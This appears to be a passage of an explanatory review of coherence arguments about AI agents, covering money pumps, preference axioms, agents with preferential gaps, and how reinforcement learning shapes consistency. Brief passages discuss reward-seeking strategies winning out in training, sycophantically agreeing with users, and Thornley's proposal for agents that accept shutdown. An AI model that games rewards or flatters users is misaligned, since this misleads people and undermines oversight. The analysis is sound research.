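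Gustafsson objects that a resolute agent must sometimes act against its own preferences among the remaining options because of options it no longer has. That may be a fair criticism of the agent's rationality, but it doesn't show that the agent loses money. Resoluteness helps less with cyclic preferences. Whichever city the taxi passenger plans to end up in, she prefers another, so she has no best plan to stick to.

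Critics of independence also argue that it can be reasonable to prefer a lottery to each of its prizes. The economist Mark Machina imagined a mother who has one treat and two children, and who would rather toss a coin than choose which child gets it. Suppose the coin favours her daughter. If only the remaining options mattered, the mother should toss again, because she still prefers a toss to handing over the treat. But she gives her daughter the treat, because her son has already had his chance.

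A defender of independence can treat "the daughter wins a fair toss" and "the mother favours the daughter" as different outcomes, so that the mother's preference no longer violates independence. But if agents may draw any distinction they like, no behaviour counts as incoherent. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as different only when it is rational to care about the difference.

The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant has also argued against independence. The axiom seems compelling because, once the coin has landed, the result that didn't happen looks irrelevant. An updateless agent rejects this, since its choice after tails can depend on what it would have received after heads. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales mentions Garrabrant's suggestion that the argument for expected utility fails if agents follow a particular rival to the standard decision theories.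 The money pumps against Allais preferences therefore work against agents that reconsider at every step, which an AI system need not do.

### Continuity

Gustafsson's example of a continuity violation is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, prefers one to sudden death, and will not accept any chance of death, however small, for the second candy bar. He offers only what he calls "almost" a money-pump argument against such preferences, and Bales explains why it falls short. The agent would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of death, and the same penny to avoid a risk of 1%, 0.1%, or any smaller risk. The agent gets a real reduction in risk for its penny, so it has no guaranteed loss, though paying may look foolish.

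Bales also doubts that capable AI systems would avoid such payments. A system designed to promote wellbeing might assign infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, and would then pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. A swindler could not easily exploit this by promising infinite value in return for £100, because the system would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether £100 could do more good elsewhere.

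Dropping the continuity axiom weakens the forecast that AI agents will be coherent only to a limited degree. An agent that satisfies the other three axioms still behaves like a maximiser, but with ranked priorities. For instance, it first minimises the chance of death, and considers candy only when choosing between options with the same chance of death. Bales suggests that theorists could adopt this model or keep continuity as a simplifying assumption.

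### What the cited theorems prove

AI theorists have often condensed these arguments into the claim that "coherence theorems" show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley, who wants to train agents with incomplete preferences, replies that no such theorem exists. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey link axioms to utility functions without mentioning losses. Dutch book arguments do involve losses, but they constrain only credences, so an agent could avoid every Dutch book and still have the taxi passenger's preferences. Cox's theorem involves neither losses nor preferences.

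Thornley traces the claim to Omohundro, who in 2007 set out to derive expected utility from an absence of vulnerabilities, without assuming any axioms. Thornley thinks the derivation fails because Omohundro overlooked completeness and continuity. Omohundro treated the absence of cycles as if it produced a full ranking, but an agent with no preferences has no cycles and ranks nothing. For choices under uncertainty, Omohundro drew on a 1987 argument by the economist Jerry Green, who had assumed every axiom except independence.

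Money pumps partly support the claim that incoherent preferences lead to losing trades, but Thornley points out that each depends on assumptions about how the agent chooses, such as Decision-Tree Separability. An AI system might not satisfy these assumptions, in which case the argument would not apply to it.

The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem is the closest thing to the missing theorem. On Arbital, Yudkowsky calls it the real argument for weighing outcomes by probabilities. Suppose a stallholder must choose her stock before she knows the weather.

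| Stock | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 10 | 0 |
| Ice cream | 0 | 10 |
| Newspapers | 4 | 4 |

Tossing a coin between umbrellas and ice cream gives her an expected utility of 5 in either weather, so newspapers are dominated. No credence can justify choosing them either, because if her credence in rain is r, umbrellas are worth 10r and ice cream 10(1 − r), and at least one of those is 5 or more. If newspapers were instead worth 6 in either weather, no mixture of the other two would match them in both kinds of weather, and they would be the best choice for any r between 0.4 and 0.6.

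Wald's theorem generalises the example. If there are finitely many states and options, and the agent may choose between options at random, a strategy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probabilities that are all above zero. The same holds if the stallholder hears a forecast first. Her options are then policies, such as stocking umbrellas if the forecast is for rain and ice cream otherwise, and an undominated policy maximises expected utility for some starting credences updated on the forecast by Bayes' theorem.

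Wald's theorem assumes completeness, because every cell of the table contains a number. The stallholder can already compare any two results, and the theorem adds only the probabilities. If there were results she could neither rank nor regard as equally good, she would have no single number to write down. In *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006), the statistician Robert Nau removed completeness from a standard set of axioms and showed that the agent's preferences then correspond to a set of expected utility functions rather than a single one.

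Some defenders reply that nobody meant "coherence theorem" so strictly. Arbital's broad formula is that an agent that isn't defeating itself in a particular way must have a corresponding kind of coherence, and Yudkowsky describes his own examples as intuitive arguments rather than proofs. Any plain-English version of a theorem leaves out some of its conditions. There are also more limited theorems. For example, if an agent has a fixed price for swapping any option for any other, and no series of swaps can return it to its original option with less money, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepts this theorem, but it rules out only cycles, and giving the agent a price for every swap already assumes completeness. The two sides largely agree about the mathematics but differ over whether completeness is a technical condition that a summary may omit or the main thing the forecast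 needed to establish.

In *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), the AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell answer a different objection, that nobody will ever try to money-pump a real agent. Their theorem concerns an agent that moves between states for a fixed number of steps, with no trades and no exploiter. The result of every move is certain, and only the final state has value. Suppose the agent could move to any state at each step but always stays where it is. It then ends in state 1 or state 2 depending on where it started, though it could have reached either from the other. That policy is optimal only if all final states are equally valuable, in which case the agent's choices make no difference to the value of the outcome. The theorem shows that incoherence can matter without an adversary. However, it judges the agent's behaviour by a single valuation of all the final states.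 An agent with a preferential gap between every pair of states could stay put without ever missing a state it preferred.

### Agents with preferential gaps

Thornley's example is an agent with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The agent prefers neither, and adding or removing a dollar need not change that. Let A be the egg, A− the egg with a dollar less, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but has gaps between B and each of them. It starts with A and knows that two trades are coming. It can first keep A or swap it for B. If it swaps, it can then keep B or swap it for A−. Its preferences permit both swaps, but if it makes both, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A. An agent indifferent between A and B would prefer B to A−, so it would refuse the second swap.

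The agent's preferences permit this loss but do not force it. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, the agent then refuses A− and keeps the album. He argues that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows which trades are coming and can predict its own later choices, this policy protects it against every money pump for completeness and never requires it to act against its preferences.

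To see why, suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between X and Y. Since it looked ahead, at least one of them is not worse than A. If X is worse than A, the policy requires the agent to choose Y. This would go against its preferences only if Y were worse than X. But then Y would also be worse than A, and the agent would have foreseen that both options were worse than what it gave up.

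Another of Thornley's rules prevents missed gains. If the agent can trade A for B and then trade B for A plus a dollar, it shouldn't keep A just because it doesn't prefer B to A.

Gustafsson agrees that the two-step pump fails as a scheme for exploiting people, so he builds a longer one that he thinks forces the loss. The agent starts with the egg and receives up to four offers, one at a time. Accepting any offer ends the game.

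| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg, $1 poorer | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Egg, $2 poorer | Offer 3 |
| 3 | Album | Offer 4 |
| 4 | Album, $1 poorer | Egg, at no cost |

At the fourth offer, the agent might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with the album but $1 poorer, and could not lead to anything it prefers to the album, so it should accept the album as a precaution. At the second offer, it has a gap between the album and the egg at a cost of $2, so again it might accept or refuse. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost it $2, and could not lead to anything it prefers to the egg at a cost of $1. It pays the $1 as a precaution, though it could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers.

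Gustafsson lists ten assumptions behind this argument. Besides Decision-Tree Separability, they include the claim that a series of choices can be irrational only if some choice, credence or preference within it is. He also assumes that the rationality of a choice doesn't depend on what the agent will in fact do later. An agent with Thornley's policy doesn't need the precaution. Once it has turned down the album, it won't accept the album at a cost of $1, and once it has refused to pay $1 for the egg, it won't pay $2. Gustafsson regards options already turned down as sunk costs, which shouldn't influence a rational agent. But anyone forecasting how AI systems will behave needs a reason to think they will ignore such options, since a program can easily store a list of them. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how AI systems behave, though he leaves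 the question open.

Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and the full independence axiom assume completeness, but his arguments against cycles and Allais-style reversals do not. If completeness fails, money pumps still count against the taxi passenger and the Allais player, but they no longer show that a rational agent's preferences can be represented by a utility function.

An agent could satisfy completeness without having considered every pair of options, as long as it had a method that would always reach a verdict. Gustafsson compares this to a calculator, which doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers but has a method for working out any sum. So the limits of a finite mind don't refute the axiom on their own.

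Petersen turned Thornley's idea into a set of proofs. He considers agents whose preferences may have gaps but contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. Under his rule, the agent lists the plans that are acceptable when it chooses, drops any that was earlier strictly worse than another plan on the list, and picks from the rest. He proves that such an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when it knows the results of its choices. The result extends to uncertainty, though Petersen simplifies by giving the agent exact credences. If the agent makes a fresh plan at every step, he also has to assume that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. He can drop that assumption for an agent that reasons backwards from its later choices.

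A rule that lets past choices restrict later ones might gradually turn an agent with gaps in its preferences into one without them, which Petersen calls trammelling. He shows that this does not happen when no new options appear, and that when unforeseen options do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far it can go. A commenter on Petersen's article objects that all the trammelling happens at the start, when the agent picks its plan. Petersen's example of a hungry and thirsty mule suggests that this objection holds for a single journey but not for the mule's behaviour over many. The mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, so it sets off towards one of them arbitrarily. From then on, an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming it prefers that one. But it could just as well have gone the other way, and a slightly bigger bale of hay need not have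 changed that.

Philosophers also disagree about how an agent with preference gaps should choose between gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains the egg and which contains the album, and someone adds a dollar to the first box. Both boxes offer the same chances of the egg and the album, so the first seems better. But however the coin landed, the first box holds one treasure plus a dollar and the second holds the other treasure, and the agent has no preference between those. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent must prefer the box with the extra dollar. Others argue that it may choose either. This dispute is about how agents with gaps should choose, so it gives no reason to expect agents to lack gaps.

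### Whether agents would gain by closing the gaps

An agent with gaps in its preferences might do better without the gaps, even if it can avoid sure losses with them. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that it would. They model such an agent as a committee of two people, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
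|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee therefore has a gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings. Before any offers arrive, they can sign a contract in which each promises to give up his veto with some probability. Suppose that over a hundred evenings, John's promise would turn ten mushroom pizzas into anchovy, and David's would turn twenty anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. If John's promise always takes effect and David's does so with probability one half, then on average the number of anchovy pizzas stays the same and ten mushroom pizzas are replaced by pepperoni, which both men prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with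 gaps of this kind has an incentive to commit to complete preferences.

They present the argument as a sketch and list several weaknesses. For example, it assumes that John and David agree about which offers are likely, and that they think ahead when they write the contract but not when they trade. In reply, Thornley focuses on the second assumption, arguing that the committee misses out because it judges each swap in isolation. An agent that could see both swaps coming would go from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni without any contract. If it couldn't see them coming, it wouldn't notice that it had missed anything, so it would have no reason to change its preferences.

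Completing a short-sighted agent's preferences does not always help. Suppose the agent has a preference gap between A and B and picks A with probability p. Half the time, picking B would have led to an improved version of A, and half the time, picking A would have led to an improved version of B. The chance that the agent misses an improvement on what it ends up with is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so committing it to A or to B makes no difference. Completion helps only if some offers are more likely than others and someone knows which.

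A developer could fill the gaps in an agent's preferences, or the training process could do so without any foresight on the agent's part. Wentworth and Lorell mention both possibilities, and Thornley accepts that they might complete an agent's preferences. The argument then gives a reason to expect gaps to disappear during training, but the reason is not that a capable agent with gaps would be exploitable.

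*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) applies the case against completeness by proposing tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a task but don't add up to a single utility function. Thornley's proposal for agents that accept shutdown also relies on gaps in the agents' preferences. Wentworth and Lorell wrote their article partly in response to Thornley's proposal, and they conclude that it will fail unless there is a way around their argument. Thornley thinks developers who want such agents should use training to preserve the gaps, though he acknowledges that training may make this difficult.

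## Whether training and competition would remove incoherence

A proof that incoherent preferences can cost an agent money does not show that the agent will stop having them. For that to happen, something has to change the agent in response to the loss. AI theorists have suggested that the agent itself, its developers, the training process, or competition with other agents might do this.

### Agents that repair themselves

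In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improving systems will converge on a design from von Neumann's economics, with a single principle for allocating all their computing power and physical resources. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he used the word "drives" for such tendencies, which he said advanced AI systems of any design will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He argued that a goal-seeking system will study and improve its own workings, then clarify its goals, express them as a utility function, and try to act like a rational agent in economic theory.

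In the text of his talk, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro counts a system as exploited when it uses up resources without gaining anything it values, so an exploited system has a motive for the repair. The taxi passenger who pays $150 to end up back in Berkeley has lost money, which she values. An AI system in her position could find the $150 in its records, trace the loss to its three preferences about cities, and rewrite one of them.

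To correct its own incoherence, a system must keep records, connect a loss with its cause, be able to alter the part of itself responsible, and prefer the altered version. A language-model agent might manage the first two steps by reading a log of its work. But whatever produces its preferences is spread across the parameters of a neural network, which the agent normally can't edit while it works. Bales thinks it's unclear whether AI systems will modify themselves as Omohundro described. He thinks AI is more likely to help developers build better systems, perhaps by generating training data or discovering better training algorithms.

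### Removing the losses that humans can foresee

Yudkowsky's argument on Arbital applies even to agents that don't rewrite themselves. He claims that violations of coherence correspond to behaviour that leaves the agent visibly worse off, as the circular taxi ride does. He then argues that a strong and general optimisation process will remove such behaviour whenever a better alternative is easy to see and easy to compute. The process needn't involve any knowledge of the theorems. A programmer who sees the agent wasting money on taxis will want to fix the program, and reinforcement learning will favour a version that stays put and keeps the money. He also assumes that any flaw simple enough for humans to predict is simple enough for the agent, or the process that made it, to find. He concludes, as described earlier, that humans will be unable to predict any large violation.

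He limits the conclusion to foreseeable violations because he accepts that real agents can't avoid all violations. Suppose someone asks an agent how likely a difficult theorem is to be true, and it answers 0.3. They then ask how likely it is that the theorem and a certain lemma, a smaller result useful for proving it, are both true. The question suggests a way to prove the theorem, so the agent answers 0.4. These answers are incoherent because two claims can't be more probable together than one of them is alone, yet the agent has seen no new outside evidence and never held both credences at once. If humans could predict this lapse, the agent could probably predict it too, and look for the lemma before giving its first answer.

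The weakest premise is that every violation corresponds to a loss. Agents with preferential gaps violate completeness, but Thornley and Petersen showed that the right policy can protect them from sure losses. Yudkowsky allows that humans might be able to predict some incoherence in advanced agents if it does the agents no damage, because removing it wouldn't be worth even a tiny amount of computing power. If Thornley's policy works as intended, his agents' preferential gaps fall under this exception.

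Yudkowsky lists other ways the forecast could fail. An optimisation process powerful enough to produce a highly capable agent might still overlook one form of incoherence, though the flaw would last only if the agent also tolerated it when improving itself. There are so many possible designs for a mind that the argument probably fails for some of them. There may be something better than probability theory and expected utility, and humans haven't existed long enough to rule that out. Developers might also build a highly capable system by running known algorithms with enormous computing power, then prevent it from modifying itself or building other agents.

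Yudkowsky and alexei (2015) argue in *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* that powerful agents will have been through strong optimisation. They give two reasons, either of which would be enough. The practical ways of producing powerful agents tend to involve strong and general optimisation, and a powerful agent would probably apply such optimisation to itself. Yudkowsky put the probability at 75% for agents powerful enough to affect humanity's survival or long-term future. Someone who accepts that figure, and is 90% confident that strongly optimised agents appear coherent, gets a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 that such agents are strongly optimised and appear coherent, plus whatever chance they give to such agents being coherent without strong optimisation.

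Yudkowsky also advises developers not to make a plan for building AI safely depend on the assumption that an advanced agent will become coherent, unless the plan has further safeguards. If safety required an incoherent agent, he thinks developers might be able to build one, but it would be difficult because they would have to contend with both the optimisation that produced the agent and any that the agent applied to itself.

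### Pressure from the agent, its makers and its rivals

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes a weaker claim but is more specific about the mechanism. She describes three ways incoherence could create pressure for change. The agent may have an incentive to reform its own preferences, the people or processes that produce it may favor greater coherence, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

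Her example is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for its user. It first offers to pay $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and finally a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the classes that justified the upgrade. Suppose the program wants its user to have a gym membership, a better membership and more money, but weighs these aims differently in each comparison. It then has its own reason to change, because it is giving away money it would rather keep. The user has the same reason to want it fixed, and a rival company could win the user over with an assistant that stops at $5.

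The first route depends on conflict inside the agent, which may be invisible from outside. Grace compares two parked cars. The couple in one is enjoying a conversation, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the quarrelling couple has a reason to settle the matter and drive off. Grace expects that resolving such a conflict will usually leave an agent's preferences close to what they were. If it once treated a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on a figure such as twelve rather than acquire a strange new goal.

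Grace worked out only the first route in detail and expected the other two to be similar. They differ because developers and users want an agent that serves them, which isn't always a more coherent one. She imagines an agent that consistently values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. The agent is coherent, but an owner who never gives more than thirteen blue balls for a red one has a reason to change it. By the same reasoning, developers could make an agent less coherent by training it to follow all of their instructions when those instructions conflict.

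Competition selects whole products, so incoherence can survive in an agent that is better overall. Suppose one company's agent completes 5% more tasks than a rival's but wastes 1% of its budget on inconsistent purchases. Many customers would still choose it. Over time the company could still gain by removing the waste, if someone noticed it and the repair cost less than the loss.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong these pressures are. She notes that they haven't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, but that designed computers have sometimes quickly achieved what took biological and cultural evolution that long. The strength of the pressures depends on how hard it is for an agent to reform, and therefore on its means of detecting and correcting its own conflicts. She also leaves open whether a truly incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform, and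 Bales turns this doubt into an objection.

### Whether the repair is worth its cost

Bales accepts that developers' work, the selection of more capable systems, and AI-assisted development will probably make AI systems less exploitable than they would otherwise be. He denies that this leads to full immunity to exploitation, and he thinks the drawbacks of full immunity would probably outweigh its benefits.

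Bales argues in part that being exploitable harms an agent only if someone exploits it. That person must know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and be able to offer the necessary trades. If an AI system has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can profit from them. Agents can also lose out with no exploiter present, when ordinary events offer them a bad series of choices. Bales replies that this risk justifies protection only against the series likely to arise naturally.

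An agent that satisfies the axioms can still be exploited in other ways. A fraudster can feed it false information, a better-informed investor can profit from its mistakes, and a stronger party can threaten it. An adversary who finds that the agent has no cyclic preferences can switch to one of these methods. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance each year that someone will try to money-pump a company's agent, at a cost to the company of $10,000, and that half of these people would take the same amount by fraud if the pump failed. Immunity to money pumps is then worth 0.01 × 0.5 × $10,000, or $50 a year.

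The figure could be much higher for widely used AI systems. Bales notes that an adversary might obtain an AI system's source code, which could make some forms of exploitation more likely. Someone with a private copy could take their time searching for a series of trades that leaves the system worse off, and a series that worked on that copy might then work on every other copy.

However, Bales argues that developers who spend effort on making an agent's preferences consistent could have spent it on improving the agent's financial reasoning, which might save more money. He concedes that this trade-off could disappear with enough optimisation to make every worthwhile improvement, but doubts that real development will reach that point. Exact consistency also requires a great deal of computation, though Bales thinks an agent could approximate it with less.

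He also suggests that consistency may get harder as agents become more capable, because they distinguish more possibilities and form finer preferences between them. With 10 options, there are 120 sets of three in which a cycle could occur, and with 100 there are 161,700. An agent that learned each comparison separately would therefore have far more chances to be inconsistent. An agent that scored every option and compared the scores would have no cycles however many options it considered, but it would need a way to score different kinds of things on the same scale.

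His most unusual objection concerns an AI system that helps to design its successor. Suppose the system has the taxi passenger's cyclic preferences. It might make the successor's preferences transitive by reversing the preference for Berkeley over San Jose and keeping the other two. The successor will then pay $50 to travel from Berkeley to San Jose, even though the original system prefers Berkeley.

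Reversing a different preference only moves the problem to another pair of cities. The only complete and transitive successor that reverses none of the three preferences is indifferent between all the cities, so it would never pay for any of the rides the original wanted. Every repair therefore has some drawback by the original's own preferences. The original might still accept one if it expected to lose more by going round in circles than its successor would lose on unwanted rides. The objection also assumes that the original cares where its successor ends up. If it cared only about its own location, the successor's taste in cities would not matter to it.

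Bales doesn't measure any of these costs and benefits, and he says only that the costs are plausibly greater. He ends by making a weaker forecast, that AI systems will be pushed towards the behaviour of unexploitable agents, mostly in situations they are likely to meet and above all where exploitation is a serious risk. This is fairly close to Yudkowsky's position. Yudkowsky never predicted immunity to every possible money pump. He expected the large flaws that humans can foresee to disappear, and these are also among the flaws humans are most likely to exploit. The two still disagree, mainly about damaging flaws that seldom matter in practice. Bales expects some of them to survive, while Yudkowsky expects an advanced agent to remove any that humans could predict.

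### Agents made of habits

The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed shard theory, which holds that a trained agent's values are "shards", influences on decisions that particular situations activate and that reward strengthens. The discussion so far has instead treated preferences as things an agent could list and correct. A mammal's fear, playfulness and friendships evolved because they helped its ancestors survive and reproduce, but the animal pursues safety, play and company for their own sake, and how much each matters to it depends on the situation. Supporters of shard theory expect a trained neural network to resemble such an animal more than a program that ranks every outcome on one fixed scale.

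They also doubt that such an agent would turn itself into an expected utility maximiser, since it would have to override values it now holds. For the same reason, a person might refuse a pill that would make them maximise one simple utility function. Critics reply that a sufficiently capable agent would notice that its habits conflict and refine them to get more of what it wants. Even an agent that did not change its own values might build a more coherent one, much as people with changeable values now build AI systems. Or a designer could wrap the habits in a program that proposes plans, scores each on a fixed scale and carries out the best.

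Participants in this debate often discuss agents with a single, simple goal that never changes, but the coherence axioms don't require goals to be simple or permanent. An agent that wants coffee in the morning and tea in the evening has context-dependent preferences and loses nothing by them. An agent's habits create waste when they lead it to treat the same thing inconsistently. For example, an office-management agent might have learned to buy chairs when stock runs low and to sell them when storage fills up. If it buys chairs for $90 each and sells identical ones for $60 a week later, it loses $30 on each chair it resells. It could avoid this loss by checking next month's needs before selling, without ranking everything else it might do.

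Agents made of habits can therefore revise themselves, but local repairs may not give them a single utility function. Each repair removes a loss the agent has noticed, so habits that never operate in the same situation may remain inconsistent with each other.

### What reinforcement learning rewards

Reinforcement learning changes an agent according to its scores on training tasks. An agent that earned the highest possible score on every task would be consistent on those tasks, in the sense that its choices would all maximise the same reward. The scores don't directly affect its choices in situations that never arise in training. Bales therefore expects an AI system to come closest to maximising expected utility in settings similar to those it was trained in.

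Even within training, rewards can teach inconsistency. Suppose one set of tasks rewards an agent for spending $20 to save a customer ten minutes, while another rewards it for refusing to spend $10 to save the same customer the same time. The agent scores best by learning both rules. Once deployed, it may apply both rules to one customer and waste money that it would have saved by putting a single price on time. Training won't correct this unless some task includes both decisions and scores their combined result.

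The size of the correction depends on how common a behaviour already is. Many developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model makes several attempts at the same task. Each attempt receives an "advantage", which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training then makes the above-average attempts more likely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how a behaviour spreads under this method:

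Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Here Δθ is how much one batch of attempts increases the behaviour's log-weight, the logarithm of how strongly the model favours it. π is the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is the average advantage of those attempts, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. If attempts with the behaviour score g standard deviations higher than attempts without it, then Ā = (1 − π)g, because the advantages in a group average zero. The gain is therefore proportional to π(1 − π)g.

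Suppose a model sometimes checks a purchase against earlier ones for consistency. If it does this in half its attempts, π(1 − π) is 0.25. If it does so in only 1% of them, π(1 − π) is 0.0099, and the habit spreads about 25 times more slowly for the same benefit. If it never checks, training has nothing to reinforce. If checking doesn't improve the score, g is zero and training doesn't reinforce the habit, however common it is.

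The developers of the Beam model found that its behaviour before reinforcement learning helped to predict its behaviour afterwards, though some behaviours became much more or less common. They predicted the changes more accurately by combining a behaviour's initial frequency with its advantage under the reward, and compared predicted with actual gains across 318 training runs. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a similar "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the strategies a model happens to explore first can affect what it learns. Two models trained with the same rewards could therefore differ in how consistent they become.

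More varied training would bring more conflicts to light, but it may also favour reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* studies the effect of variety with a simple mathematical model in which an AI system can approach each task either with a local habit suited to that task or by reasoning about how to get reward (reward-seeking). Practice at either may carry over to other tasks. When reward-seeking gives an advantage in skill and carries over at least as well as local habits, adding more environments (the settings in which training tasks take place) makes it more likely to prevail. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments this takes. The model's assumptions are admittedly unrealistic. For example, it assumes that getting better at local habits never makes a system better at reward-seeking. A system could also earn full reward without ever thinking about reward, by memorising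 a good action for every training environment.

A limited training budget could add to the advantage of general strategies. Suppose a developer can run only 1,000 rounds of training. If the developer splits them evenly among 10 environments, a habit that works in only one environment gets 100 rounds of practice. With 1,000 environments, that habit gets one round, while a strategy that works everywhere still gets all 1,000.

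This advantage affects coherence only indirectly, because a strategy can work everywhere without being coherent. An agent that judged every option by its expected reward would compare them all on one scale, and its preferences would contain no cycles as long as its reward estimates were consistent. But agreeing with whatever the user believes may also earn good scores in many environments, and an agent that does this will give a claim a high probability when the user believes it and a low probability when the user doesn't.

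*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on different models and reinforcement learning setups. Researchers could apply this general framework to coherence by treating consistency as a trait. They could measure, for instance, how often a model puts the same price on the same item in two differently worded tasks, and whether that becomes more common as they add environments.

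## Whether acting as if maximising utility rules anything out

Even if training or competition made AI agents coherent, this would help forecasters only if coherent agents behave differently from incoherent ones. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that they need not behave differently, because any behaviour maximises some utility function.

### A utility function for a twitching robot

One of Shah's examples is a robot that does nothing but twitch. Suppose it twitches left, right and right again, then stops. If we give this sequence a utility of 1 and the other seven possible sequences of three twitches a utility of 0, the robot has maximised utility. The same method works for any agent. We list what it would do after every possible series of events, then give a utility of 1 to every history in which it follows the list and 0 to all the others.

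An observer sees only the choices an agent makes, and can describe their outcomes in whatever way makes the choices consistent. This doesn't contradict von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because their axioms cover preferences between all possible lotteries, including ones nobody will ever offer. Preferences over so many lotteries can easily break the axioms.

Bales applies the objection to an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences look cyclic, but perhaps it likes bananas best at one o'clock, carrots at two and apples at three, so that each penny bought what it most wanted at the time. Gustafsson would count having the same fruit at different times as different outcomes only if it were rational to care about the time. That rule may settle whether the agent is rational,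 but a forecaster needs to know which distinctions an AI system will actually care about.

### Snapshots and histories

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo asks whether a better definition of outcomes would solve the problem. If outcomes are snapshots of the world at a single moment, the taxi passenger who pays $150 to end up back in Berkeley is incoherent. But if outcomes are whole histories, her choices could be coherent, because she may enjoy travelling in circles. Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires an agent to care about snapshots.

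Many reasonable goals concern how events unfold over time, not just the state of the world at one moment. An author might want at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. The state of the world at any one moment couldn't show whether she had succeeded, because records might be lost or forged. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. Limits on the time or resources an AI system may use for a task also concern more than a single moment.

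Snapshots never repeat exactly. When the passenger returns to Berkeley, she is older and remembers the trip. If the snapshot includes those differences, she has never faced the same choice twice, so her choices can't conflict. But if it leaves out her memory, an agent that travels somewhere to learn something and then returns will seem to have gained nothing from the trip.

In everyday life people ignore such details. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later seems inconsistent, even though the second offer comes with a memory of refusing the first. The axioms include no rule for which details to ignore. Ngo therefore recommends predicting real behaviour with Shah's looser, openly subjective notion of "goal-directedness" instead of formal coherence. He later lost confidence in his two definitions but stood by the broad argument.

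### Beliefs that choices cannot reveal

An observer can also explain odd behaviour by attributing odd beliefs to the agent. Bales notes that a model of an AI system will therefore rule nothing out unless it constrains the system's probabilities as well as its utilities. Suppose we know that the taxi passenger wants only money. Her trip still maximises expected utility if she believes she has a one in ten chance of winning $2,000 for completing the circle, since that chance is worth $200 and the trip costs $150.

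Choices that satisfy all of Savage's axioms don't settle the agent's credences either. His theorem yields a single set of credences only if a prize is assumed to have the same utility in every state of the world. Without that assumption, different credences can fit the same choices, as Baccelli (2019) shows in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. Suppose two observers try to explain how Ben chooses between bets on tomorrow's weather. One thinks he has a credence of 1/2 in rain and values every dollar at 1. The other thinks he has a credence of 1/3 in rain and values a dollar at 1.5 if it rains, perhaps because he will need a taxi, and at 0.75 if it stays dry.

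| Bet | Expected utility, first observer | Expected utility, second observer |
|---|---|---|
| $60 if it rains | 1/2 × 60 = 30 | 1/3 × 60 × 1.5 = 30 |
| $40 if it stays dry | 1/2 × 40 = 20 | 2/3 × 40 × 0.75 = 20 |
| $28 either way | 1/2 × 28 + 1/2 × 28 = 28 | 1/3 × 42 + 2/3 × 21 = 28 |

The observers will agree about every such bet, so Ben's choices can't show which of them is right. In general, we can replace the probability p of each state with any other probability q above zero, as long as the new probabilities sum to 1 and we multiply the utilities in that state by p/q. Each product of probability and utility then stays the same. In the earlier example, an agent would rather win $100 if it rains than on a fair coin toss. We can infer from this preference that its credence in rain is above 0.5 only if we assume that $100 is worth the same to it in any weather.

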